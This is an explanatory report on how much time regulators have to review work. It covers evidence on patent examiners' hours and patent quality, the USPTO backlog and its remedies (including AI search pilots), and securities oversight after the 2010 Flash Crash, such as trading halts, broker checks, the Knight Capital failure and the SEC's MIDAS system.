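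*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) used secondary drug patents, such as those on slow-release versions of known drugs, to test again whether examiners' hours affect their decisions. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, but judging whether a slow-release version is obvious takes more work. If lack of time was the problem, promotions, which reduce an examiner's hours per application, should harm decisions on secondary patents more than decisions on patents for the compounds themselves.

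The study covered 3,313 secondary patents and 791 active-ingredient patents on approved drugs. It measured validity using the decisions of the European Patent Office, which spends more time on each application. The share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed was 9.7 percentage points lower in the year after a promotion than in the year before. For active-ingredient patents, the decline was 2.3 points and not statistically significant. The difference between the two declines was statistically significant, but the comparison included only 162 active-ingredient patents.

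The European approval rate for secondary patents fell when examiners were promoted, stayed low for several months and then recovered. Examiners had not regained the lost hours, so they may have adapted to having fewer. The fall might also have happened because examiners worked hard to win the promotion and eased off afterward. Frakes and Wasserman doubt this because examiners who made better decisions were not promoted noticeably faster.

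The best evidence that hours themselves matter is probably from 2010, when the US patent office gave all examiners two more hours per application, regardless of promotion. After the change, the European Patent Office allowed a larger share of the secondary patents that US examiners granted, but there was no effect on active-ingredient patents. Because all examiners got the time at once, another change in the same period could have contributed, but it would have had to affect secondary patents alone.

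### The case for looking less closely

Lemley called the patent office "rationally ignorant", meaning that finding out whether every patent is valid would cost more than the answers are worth. He estimated that owners sue or collect royalties on only about 5% of patents. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees. When a patent ends up in court, lawyers and experts may spend thousands of hours on whether it is valid. He therefore thought it cheaper to examine those few closely than to examine every patent more carefully.

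Lemley considered what would happen if the patent office doubled examination time from 18 hours per application to 36. He assumed that the cost of an application, including lawyers, would rise by half, from $20,000 to $30,000 for a new one. Even with 10% fewer applications, total spending would rise by $1.52 billion a year, from $4.33 billion to $5.85 billion. Companies spent about $2.62 billion a year on patent lawsuits and licensing. If closer examination prevented 10% of patents, they would save a tenth of that, or $262 million.

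Lemley then tried more generous assumptions. Courts invalidated 46% of the patents they ruled on. Removing that share of all litigated and licensed patents would save $1.21 billion, still less than the cost. But his calculation depends on the view that a bad patent does little harm unless its owner asserts it against somebody.

### The opposite answer

In 2001 Mark Lemley's "Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office" weighed the cost of giving examiners more time against the benefits, using rough guesses for some of the figures, and concluded that the extra time was not worth paying for. In 2019 Frakes and Wasserman repeated the calculation, replacing his guesses with data on examiners whose hours per application fell when they were promoted. They found that doubling examiners' hours would be worth the cost.

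| Effect of doubling the hours | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
| Fall in litigation | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Added cost per year | $1,520 million, including applicants' lawyers | $660 million, for examiners only |
| Savings on disputes | $262 million | $603 million |
| Savings on applicants' lawyers | None | $301 million |
| Net result | Loss of $1,258 million | Gain of $244 million |

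The $603 million consists of $491 million in court costs and $112 million from challenges heard by the Patent Office's appeal board. Both figures are discounted at 3% a year because most disputes begin years after the office grants a patent.

The larger fall in litigation does not by itself reverse Lemley's conclusion. A 44% reduction in his $2.62 billion of litigation costs would save about $1.15 billion, which is still less than his estimate of the cost of doubling examiners' hours. Combining his 10% reduction with the lower cost estimate of $660 million also gives a loss. Doubling the hours saves money only with both the larger reduction and the lower cost, so the dispute depends as much on estimates of lawyers' fees as on the effect of bad patents.

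Lemley expected examiners with more time to find more prior art and write more rejections, which applicants would pay lawyers to answer. Frakes and Wasserman found that applications took 0.56 fewer rounds with GS-7 examiners, who get more time, than with GS-14 examiners, and concluded that more time would reduce legal bills. That estimate leaves out applications with three or more rounds, which are likely to be the most expensive. They describe assuming no change in legal fees as the conservative choice, but without the $301 million in saved fees, their measured savings are less than the cost of the extra time. Their annual saving in court costs, before discounting, also ranges from $332 million to $882 million under plausible assumptions about how far lawsuits go before they settle, and the difference is larger than the whole net gain.

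The litigation estimate also comes from promotions. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the savings depend on the earlier finding that examiners short of time make mistakes. If weaker supervision caused some of those mistakes, extra hours would prevent fewer lawsuits than estimated.

Frakes and Wasserman did not put a dollar value on several harms from invalid patents, including higher prices and obstacles to later inventions. Counting these harms could easily make the extra hours worthwhile. The two also left out the difficulty of hiring. Doubling the time per application without slowing the office would take 7.7 million more hours a year, the work of about 4,000 full-time examiners. If the office hired fewer, applicants would wait longer.

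IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) called the case for more time "seemingly innocuous" but said that the premise of widespread bad patents had harmed the patent system. The courts' 46% figure doesn't show how common such patents are, because it covers only the few patents that reached a judgment. Duffy (2019) contrasts rational ignorance with the general expectation in administrative law that agencies make reasoned decisions, which doesn't depend on how often anyone uses the result.

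A smaller reform might cost less. The Hamilton Project (2023) describes a proposal by Frakes and Wasserman to give more time mainly to senior examiners, who get the least time per application. They would also limit repeat applications and replace the fee for issuing a patent with higher examination fees, so that the office would no longer earn money by granting patents.

### Where a bad patent costs most

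Lemley's argument is weakest for drugs, because drug patents often matter. Of the secondary patents on approved drugs issued before 2015, 39% led to litigation. Courts do not catch all the bad patents, because around half of generic companies' challenges may end in settlements, many of which keep the generic drug off the market.

Frakes and Wasserman calculated the effect of giving examiners 50% more time for one year's secondary drug patent applications. Only about 400 secondary patents a year end up protecting an approved drug, but the patent office cannot tell in advance which ones will, so it would have to spend the extra time on all 23,400 or so applications. The extra hours would cost about $20 million and save about $32 million in litigation (95% confidence interval $4 million to $47 million).

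The effect on drug prices would be far larger. Patents on an average new drug would expire 162 days earlier, but about two-thirds of that reduction would have happened anyway through litigation, leaving 52 days. Across the 119 drugs the FDA approves in a typical year, this adds up to 16.9 years of earlier competition. If each affected drug sells for $748 million a year and generics halve the price, buyers save $6.3 billion, or about $3.9 billion in present value.

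Most of that money would come from drug companies, so it is a gain for patients and insurers but not for society as a whole. The benefit from people getting drugs they would otherwise have gone without is only about $90 million. Lower profits could also discourage research. Depending on which earlier study of drug companies is right, one year of the reform might prevent between 0.15 and 1.1 new drugs.

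Frakes and Wasserman found that the lost research would cancel the $3.9 billion gain if each missing drug was worth about $3.5 billion after research costs at the higher estimate, or $26 billion at the lower one. If only the $90 million counts, the thresholds fall to about $80 million and $600 million, and a single useful drug could exceed either.

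## The patent backlog: which remedies worked

The Patent Office has a long queue even without giving examiners more time for each application. Its backlog, which it defines as the applications still waiting for an examiner's first decision (a first office action), grew from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to a USPTO financial report (2026). The average wait for that decision rose from 14.8 months to 20.5.

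The office receives about 475,000 new applications a year, so the backlog at its peak equaled about 21 months of filings, close to the actual wait. The backlog had grown by roughly 60,000 applications a year, about an eighth of new filings.

The table adds earlier figures from *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (Kappos, 2026), by a former USPTO director. The later figures come from *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Squires, 2026), by the current director; a USPTO press release (2026); and GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026).

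| Date | Unexamined applications | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2011 | 669,625 | Kappos |
| Fiscal 2018 | 522,149 | Kappos |
| 2020 | 576,103 | USPTO |
| January 2025 | 837,928 | USPTO |
| September 2025 | 788,229 | Squires |
| April 2026 | 776,995 | USPTO |
| August 2026 | about 756,000 | GAO |
| Target for September 2026 | about 688,000 | Squires |

By August 2026 the backlog was 10% below its peak but 68,000 above the target for the end of September. It had been falling by about 3,000 a month, so the office almost certainly missed the target. At that pace, the office would not reach its longer-term goal of a backlog below 599,000 until early 2031. GAO also concluded that the office was unlikely to reach that goal before 2031 unless fewer examiners left.

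Measuring from January 2025 makes the fall in the backlog look bigger than it was, because many applicants had probably hurried to file before the office raised its fees that month. The law firm Sughrue Mion (2025) pointed out that the backlog had barely changed over the year to September 2025, from 793,824 to 788,229. The decline since then is more convincing. In April 2026 the USPTO reported that first actions were outnumbering new filings within a fiscal year for the first time in nearly a decade.

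### Work the backlog does not count

An application leaves the backlog when an examiner issues a first action, even if several more rounds follow. After a final rejection, the applicant can pay for a request for continued examination, which reopens the same application without adding to the backlog. The applicant can also file a continuation, which does add to the backlog because it is a new application that describes the same invention but makes different claims.

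Repeat applications can take up much of the patent office's time. Frakes and Wasserman report in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* that they made up close to 40% of a backlog of more than 600,000 in 2015. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that these requests have recently "ballooned", partly because the office has been getting through new applications faster. When the office issues more first actions, it rejects more applications, and some months later more applicants ask for another round of examination.

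Applicants care most about how long they wait for a final answer. GAO found that this wait rose by 11% between January 2025 and August 2026. The office put the wait at 26.2 months in January 2025, so it would now be about 29 months. Squires had told Congress in March that the office aimed to keep it below 28.1 months.

Part of the increase is harmless. The office told examiners to concentrate on the 80,000 oldest unexamined applications, and an old application raises the average only when an examiner acts on it. Kappos reports that the average wait for a first action fell from 22.6 months in fiscal 2025 to 20.8 in fiscal 2026 through July, as one would expect once examiners had worked through the oldest cases. But if examiners did more first actions by putting off later rounds, the office moved some of the delay to a queue that its headline figure doesn't include.

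Design patents, which protect a product's appearance, have a separate queue, where both the backlog and the wait shrank. The number of unexamined applications fell by 28% between January 2025 and May 2026, to 62,166. The wait for a first action fell from 16.9 to 14 months during fiscal 2026, according to USPTO's *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026).

Some of the delay was clerical. After an examiner approves an application, staff have to prepare and mail a notice. In early 2026 a ten-person team studied this work and cut it from 25 minutes per application to 6. Weekly output rose from 6,000–7,000 notices to about 15,000, which virtually eliminated the queue, according to the USPTO. Few of the office's other remedies have such clear results, and this one did not require examiners to spend less time on applications.

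### Hiring examiners and keeping them

The backlog fell by 22% between fiscal 2011 and 2018, even though filings were growing. The wait for a first action fell from 28.0 months to 14.7 by 2019. In 2011 Congress gave the patent office power to set its own fees, and Kappos says this let it build a financial reserve and hire steadily. The office had no reserve during the 2009 recession, so when fee income fell it froze hiring and suspended training. By May 2010 it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine.

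Kappos was asking Congress to renew the power. The later record weakens the argument, because the office kept the power after 2018 and the backlog still grew by 60% to its peak. He accepts that stable finances are necessary but not sufficient.

Examiner attrition also rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025, GAO found, and it was still 7.6% in August 2026. In a workforce of about 8,500, that is about 650 departures a year instead of 250. The office receives about 56 new applications a year per examiner, so the extra 400 departures remove the capacity to handle about 22,000 applications, more than half the backlog's recent annual decline.

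The office has responded by requiring examiners to review more applications and cutting their training. Both measures free up hours immediately. But the examiners' union, former officials and others told GAO that the measures might not be sustainable and could drive more examiners to leave. The union has an interest in lighter quotas, and other changes to federal employment in 2025 may explain some of the departures. Still, an agency that keeps losing trained people can't count on maintaining its output for the five years it needs.

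By April 2026 the office was about halfway to its hiring goal. It was also bringing back experienced examiners, according to IPO's *USPTO Officials Highlight Backlog Reduction, AI Tools, and Anti-Fraud Efforts* (2026). Returning examiners need less training and can clear more cases, but senior examiners also grant more patents. New recruits would reduce the backlog less at first but would probably improve quality more.

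### Second reviewers, fast tracks and foreign searches

In 2000, after criticism of patents on online business methods, the office began having a second reviewer check any business-method application that the first examiner wanted to grant. The extra review time therefore went to grants, for which examiners do not have to give reasons.

The share of these applications that the office granted fell sharply over the next few years. The second reviewers may have caught bad patents, but examiners may also have started rejecting borderline applications to avoid the extra scrutiny. John Allison and Starling Hunter, who studied the program in 2006, found signs that applicants could avoid it by wording their claims so that the office put their applications in another category. The second review also added work, so it could only make the queue longer.

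Since 2011 applicants have been able to pay several thousand dollars for a fast track called Track One, which aims for a final decision within about a year. Other applications wait longer as a result, unless the fees pay for more examiners, who take time to train. The added delay is probably small, because in 2021 the office set a limit of 15,000 fast-track applications a year, about 3% of current filings.

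Examiners get no fewer hours for a fast-track application, so there is little reason to expect worse decisions. However, most applications stay secret for 18 months, so an examiner who searches early may miss a rival's unpublished application. Unlike the FDA's priority review, the fast track favors applicants who can pay, whether or not the public needs the invention soon.

Patent offices can also save time by using each other's work. Under the Patent Prosecution Highway, which the United States began with Japan in 2006, an applicant whose claims one office has found acceptable can ask another to examine them sooner. These applications tend to need fewer rounds of examination and succeed more often. But another office had already accepted their claims, so their success doesn't show how many hours the foreign search saved or whether American examiners were repeating foreign mistakes.

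### The 2007 attempt to limit repeat applications

In 2007 the patent office tried to reduce repeat applications directly. Its new rules would have allowed an applicant two continuations and one request for continued examination, with more only if the applicant could justify them. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline and an inventor, Triantafyllos Tafas, sued. A federal court blocked the rules the day before they were to take effect, and the office withdrew them in 2009.

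Nobody can say how much time the rules would have saved, because the office never applied them. It had found a way to reduce its workload but lacked the legal authority to use it. The objections to the rules were also reasonable. An inventor may learn only after several years which version of a product matters, and some applicants need another round of examination because the examiner's first search was poor.

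In January 2025 the office began charging extra for continuations filed more than six years after the earliest application they rely on. The fee discourages late filings without forbidding them, but companies with valuable patents can easily afford it.

### Why a busy office might grant more

Frakes and Wasserman pointed out that the patent office can save work by granting a patent earlier, because rejected applicants can keep filing. They predicted that the office would do this only when it could not keep up, and mostly in fields where rejected applicants often file again.

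The test of this prediction used data on 4.7 million applications over about twenty years. It compared grant rates before and after the office's resources deteriorated, in fields with many repeat filings and in fields with few. The test used the difference between the two groups because a general decline in application quality would have affected both. When resources were short, the office favored the fields with many repeat filings, including software, communications and medical technology.

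Something else could have affected those fields at the same time, though the study also checked for changes in patent law. If the explanation is right, a falling backlog can be a bad sign, because an office that grants doubtful patents will get fewer repeat applications and look more efficient. Frakes and Wasserman have proposed removing the fees the office earns from granted patents. This would reduce its incentive to grant but not eliminate it, because each grant would still save examiners time.

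### Checking only the patents that matter

Congress created a cheaper alternative to patent lawsuits, available since September 2012. Almost anyone, including a company accused of infringing a patent, can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the Patent Office, to cancel the patent. In the most common procedure, the office first decides whether the challenger has a reasonable likelihood of winning. If so, the board's judges hold a trial and normally rule within a year.

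This fits Lemley's argument that most patents are not worth examining closely, because judges spend time only on patents that somebody will pay to challenge. In fiscal 2025 the office received more than 1,400 petitions, made more than 1,200 decisions about whether to open a trial and issued almost 400 final decisions. According to Squires, it met every legal deadline. The office grants more than 300,000 patents a year, so it received fewer than one petition for every 200 new patents.

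Challenges cannot replace good examination. They cost tens of thousands of dollars in fees alone, which a small company may be unable to pay. In each fiscal year from 2022 to 2025, between 26% and 32% of the cases that ended were settled, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics October 2025* (2025). A settlement usually leaves the patent in force against everyone else.

In 2025 the patent office made patents harder to challenge. The director began deciding, in place of the judges, whether to refuse a petition for policy reasons, and in October also began deciding whether a petition was strong enough. By the end of the year petitions had "cratered", according to Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups*.

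Squires defends the change as more consistent and fairer to patent owners, who may otherwise face repeated challenges. It also frees judges to hear applicants' appeals against examiners' rejections. Those appeals took 14 months on average in early 2025, and by the end of the year hardly any took longer than 12 months.

Appeals matter because examiners do reject good applications. In October 2025 the judges fully reversed the examiner in 32.9% of their decisions, according to USPTO's *Appeal Statistics* (2025). But applicants appeal only rejections, so appeals cannot correct wrongly granted patents, the mistake that examiners short of time seem most likely to make. Quick examination is also harder to defend if the later check is less available. In September 2026 several members of Congress, worried about the increased denials, asked whether to put conditions on the office's power to set fees,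 according to Law360's *USPTO Policies Spur Reps To Float Conditions On Fee Power*.

### Two pilots to reduce examiners' work

The Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot began in October 2025. When an applicant volunteered, an AI tool searched for earlier inventions before an examiner read the application, and the office sent the applicant a ranked list of up to ten documents. An applicant who saw a serious problem could narrow the claims, or withdraw and recover some fees, and either step could have saved an examiner a round of work.

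USPTO planned to accept at least 1,600 applications into its ASAP! Search Pilot. By mid-April 2026 it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). It had already waived the fee and doubled the limit to 3,200, and it then extended the deadline to June 1. The pilot has closed, and USPTO explains on its program page how it intended to evaluate the pilot but gives no results.

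Applicants may have seen little reason to help the office find grounds for rejecting their applications. The tool may also have been poor. An anonymous patent attorney, commenting on the IPWatchdog article, wrote that three of the ten documents in one case were at best tangentially relevant and the other seven were not even close. That is only one case, but the 76 volunteers were also too few to provide strong evidence of time saved.

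The office has required examiners to use AI search tools on every application since July 2025, without waiting for the pilot. Squires reports that examiners now cite foreign documents more often, which suggests broader searches but does not establish that their decisions are better. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that the acting patents commissioner, Barry Schindler, said in October 2026 that AI agents could shorten review to one year.

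The PCT Informed Examination Request pilot, known as PIER, began in April 2026 and is compulsory for the applications the office selects. These applications reached the United States through an international filing system, so another authority has already searched for earlier inventions. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *USPTO PIER Pilot Program Targets PCT Backlog* (2026), the applicant must review the earlier search results and choose to go ahead, wait 12 months or abandon the application. An applicant who does not answer in time loses the application.

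Under PIER, a selected application ends unless the applicant asks to continue, instead of staying in the queue until an examiner reaches it. This could remove applications that nobody wants any more while taking almost none of examiners' time. The office is more likely to select applications for which the earlier search found a document that counts against them, so the weakest may be removed first. However, an applicant with a good invention could miss the office's letter and lose the application.

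PIER could also make the office look faster than it is. If an application waits more than 14 months for a first response, the patent normally lasts longer to make up for the delay. The PIER letter counts as that first response, although no examiner has assessed the invention. USPTO reports that only 74% of its actions in fiscal 2025 met the standard for avoiding these extensions, against a target of 80%. The pilot could raise that figure even if examiners did no more examination.

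### Whether faster work meant more mistakes

In April 2026, the USPTO said it had reduced the backlog while exceeding all its quality targets for the fiscal year. The office sets a separate target for each of four main legal requirements, such as novelty and a clear description of the invention. In a 2025 report, GAO found that 84% of the work the office reviewed met all four. If examiners satisfied each requirement in 96% of cases, and the errors were unrelated, about 85% of their work would meet all four. The office could therefore do well on every target while making at least one mistake in about one case in six.

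The reviews may also miss errors. GAO found that supervisors' checks of examiners' work probably overstated its quality. According to GAO, the patent office gave quality more weight in examiners' appraisals in 2021 but never evaluated whether their work improved. It also did not evaluate the outcomes of seven of its 14 pilot programs. *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent* (2025), an audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, examined how the patent office checked decisions on continuing applications, one kind of repeat filing, in fiscal 2021 to 2023 and called for better checks.

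The inspector general's audit covers decisions made before the effort to reduce the backlog, and GAO's 2025 findings come too early to measure its effects. Both are reasons to doubt the office's claim that quality held up, but neither can show that quality fell. GAO's 2026 warning about quality is based partly on interviews with people who opposed the new workload.

A better test would compare the same examiners' grant rates before and after the office raised their workload, as Frakes and Wasserman did with promotions. It would have to account for the office's new guidance on which inventions qualify for a patent, which could also raise grant rates. Until someone does such a study, the evidence from promotions makes it more likely that the extra output has come with more wrongly granted patents.

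## Securities regulators and high-frequency trading

Unlike a senior patent examiner with ten hours for an application, staff at a securities regulator have no time to read a stock order before it trades. High-frequency trading firms send, change and cancel orders in a tiny fraction of a second. They use automated programs, rarely hold anything for long, and try to make a very small profit on each of a huge number of trades. By common estimates, they accounted for about half of US stock trading in 2010.

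The number of orders is as much of an obstacle as their speed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock and options markets, tracks trading with a database that took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). That is about 611 billion events per trading day. A person reviewing one event per second without stopping would need more than 19,000 years to review a single day's events.

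People can still supervise such trading by writing rules in advance for computers to apply, or by working out afterwards what happened. On May 6, 2010, US stock markets had few such rules, and regulators had no complete record to work from.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. These contracts trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the stocks it owned.

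A sale of that size would usually take about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Many of the buyers were high-frequency firms, which soon tried to sell what they had bought. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling program counted those trades as volume, although they brought in almost no new buyers.

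The timeline below relies mainly on the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. Information about the end of the selling program comes from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and the Accenture price comes from *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* (2011).

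| Eastern time, p.m. | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and CME's system pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm that had been trading at around $40, change hands at one cent |
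| 2:51 | The selling program stops, with the market now rising |
| 3:00 | Since 2:40, investors have made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the drop |

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or 45 a second. At that rate, the remaining buy orders would have lasted about 23 seconds. FOW reports that long-term investors as a group had sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only 50,000. High-frequency firms and other intermediaries could not absorb the difference of 30,000, because their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching stocks, which spread the fall to the stock market.

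CME's system automatically stopped trading for five seconds if a chain of stop orders would have moved the E-mini price by more than six index points. A stop order tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and in a thin market one such sale can set off the next. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new price. The pause was too short for an investment committee to deliberate, but it let buy orders accumulate while nobody could sell.

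Stocks had no such common pause. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in stocks that moved sharply, while other exchanges carried on. CME Group argues that orders then moved to places with fewer buyers, so some stocks kept falling after futures had begun to recover. Accenture fell to one cent 104 seconds after New York slowed its trading. But CME had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges, and its explanation doesn't fit every case. 3M hit its lowest price almost five minutes before New York slowed its trading.

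Some of the strangest prices came from stub quotes, the extremely low bids or high offers that dealers post to meet a duty to quote a price when they don't intend to trade. A market-wide halt required the Dow Jones index to fall at least 10%, and it fell about 9%. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. The exchanges later canceled trades more than 60% away from the earlier price, so a sale at a 55% discount stood.

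### Nearly five months to explain 36 minutes

The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) on May 18 and their full findings on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The investigation took 147 days, almost 6,000 times as long as the crash and recovery. The preliminary report was 151 pages long, but Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) called it "not very illuminating".

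The SEC's staff analyzed 19 billion shares' worth of trades, and the best prices for more than 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond of the day. But no single record followed an order from the investor through the broker to the exchange. According to the SEC, staff had to combine records in different formats, sometimes with no common field to link them. This was slow and prone to error. Futures trades were much easier to analyze because all E-mini trades took place on one exchange, which could give the CFTC records with account numbers.

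Even with those records, economists disagreed about the cause. The joint report described a large sale that overwhelmed a nervous market, with high-frequency firms adding to the selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms' trading responded to prices in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. This suggests that the firms did not panic, but trading that is harmless on a calm day may still do damage on a bad one. The finding is not an independent check on the joint report, which relied partly on an early version of the same paper.

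The data company Nanex argued that the fund company had never submitted orders that would trade immediately. If so, its selling program waited for buyers and could hardly have pushed the price down. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. Easley and colleagues found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash, so the sale may have hit a market already in trouble. More staff in 2010 could have assembled the stock records sooner, but years later researchers were still arguing about the futures market, where the records were good.

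### Why prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao only in 2015

In April 2015 the US Justice Department announced charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. Sarao had been spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to make other traders believe there is more buying or selling interest than there is. On the day of the May 2010 flash crash, his false sell orders totaled about $200 million, and his software replaced or modified them 19,000 times. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

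Sarao traded E-minis, the part of the market with the best data, so missing records do not explain the five-year delay very well. Investigators had looked at the wrong part of that data. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of completed trades, which leave out the orders a spoofer cancels. According to prosecutors, CME had already questioned Sarao's orders and sent him a warning on the day of the crash. The case reportedly began after a Chicago trader replayed old market data, recognized the pattern and told the CFTC.

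This is fairly good evidence that the regulators were short of attention, because the records existed, and one person who had time and a suspicion found what they had missed. But the law was also unclear. Congress did not explicitly outlaw spoofing in futures markets until July 2010, and prosecutors first brought a criminal case under that provision in 2014, so a CFTC analyst who noticed Sarao on May 7, 2010 might have struggled to get him charged.

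How much Sarao contributed to the crash is still uncertain. The CFTC called him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders. But shortly before the steepest fall, he had switched off the program that placed most of the false orders, and he used similar methods on many other days when the market did not crash.

### Trading halts

Regulators introduced the first remedy long before they had explained the crash. Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" to give markets time to recover in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* (2010). According to Hamilton (2010), SEC staff already expected the exchanges to propose halts for individual stocks. The SEC approved these halts on June 10, five weeks after the crash and 16 weeks before the joint report. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved by 10% within five minutes, all exchanges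 had to stop trading it for five minutes. The exchanges later extended the halts to other stocks.

A single mistaken trade could set off one of these halts, so starting in April 2013 the exchanges replaced them with price bands, which prevent such trades. A computer takes the average price over the past five minutes and, for most large stocks, allows trades only within 5% of it. If a stock has averaged $40, it can trade between $38 and $42. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops on every exchange for five minutes. Bands are wider for smaller companies and near the close of trading.

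The rule therefore stops a $40 stock from trading at one cent two minutes later, without a regulator having to notice anything. It prevents errors of that kind almost by definition, but it's harder to tell whether pauses calm a market. In 2019 the economists Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared Nasdaq stocks that had paused with similar stocks that had not. Pauses tended to break price trends and helped prices reach a sensible level, but afterward prices were more volatile and trading cost more. In March 2020 market-wide halts stopped all US stock trading for 15 minutes on four days. On two of those days the market closed well below the level at which it had stopped, as one might expect when the bad news is real.

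Halts can also cause trouble, as they did on August 24, 2015. Stocks fell sharply at the opening after a collapse in Chinese shares, and the price bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds. The worst affected were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks and trade like a stock. Normally, a fund's price stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, many of the underlying stocks were halted or had not yet opened, so traders could not value the baskets or complete the stock side of the trade, and they stayed away. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by as much as 26%, while the index fell only about 5%.

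Some funds then hit the upper limit of their bands as they recovered, and halted again. The bands were only partly to blame. Stock openings in New York, which were partly manual, took longer than usual that morning, and many investors had left stop orders that sold at whatever price was available. The exchanges later changed their rules so that a halted stock stays closed until its main exchange has held an auction. The rules behind the 2015 halts were reasonable for a single security but made no allowance for a fund whose price depends on hundreds of others.

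### Checks before an order leaves the broker

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies before orders reach an exchange, while a trading halt can begin only afterward. Exchanges accept orders only through brokers, and some brokers had been letting trading firms send orders under the broker's name without any checks. The rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or are plainly wrong in price or size. The broker, not the customer, must manage these controls, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

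The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, so the crash cannot have prompted it, though it probably made adoption easier. Most of the rule's requirements applied from July 2011. The rule is an example of delegated review, since the SEC only writes the standard and later examines whether the broker's controls met it.

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock brokers, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician forgot the eighth. That server still held an old, unused function, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When 212 customer orders arrived, the old function kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers already had their shares. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks,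 or around 1,500 a second.

The SEC's 2013 order against Knight describes how the controls failed. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving this system with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop further orders. Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions relied entirely on people watching a screen. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the 45 minutes, staff tried to fix the error by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

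The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was much smaller than Knight's trading loss, and the risk of such a loss already gave brokers a strong reason to check their systems. Knight was legally required to block such orders automatically, but it still relied on human attention at the crucial points. An SEC inspector with enough time to study Knight's software might have found the gap in 2011, but no number of inspectors could have stepped in once trading began.

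A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 shows more clearly what such checks can do when they exist. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order worth $444 billion. According to the British regulators who fined the bank, automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it outright. For the rest, the trader received a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first few were visible, and could dismiss them all without reading them. The warnings did not stop the trader, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order. Several European markets briefly fell. The case came under British rules rather than the SEC's, but the technology is similar.

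The total harm that broker checks prevent is difficult to measure, because blocked orders don't appear in market data and brokers rarely publish their near misses.

### MIDAS

Other reforms were meant to help people understand events sooner. In January 2013 the SEC started using MIDAS (Market Information Data Analytics System), which collects the data feeds that exchanges already sell to traders. The feeds show orders, changes, cancellations and trades, with times accurate to a millionth of a second. In its first years MIDAS took in about a billion records a day. The SEC paid Tradeworx, which also did high-frequency trading, roughly $2.5 million a year for the system.

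With MIDAS, SEC staff can replay trading in a stock without first requesting data from a dozen exchanges. They can also use billions of records to test general claims, such as whether fast firms cancel more orders than they used to. The system was quite cheap, and less than three years after the 2010 flash crash, it addressed much of the difficulty staff had faced in assembling trading data.

The MIDAS feeds do not identify traders, so an analyst who sees that somebody placed and canceled a thousand orders in a second still has to ask exchanges and brokers who it was. MIDAS is therefore much more useful for explaining how a market moved than for catching a manipulator.

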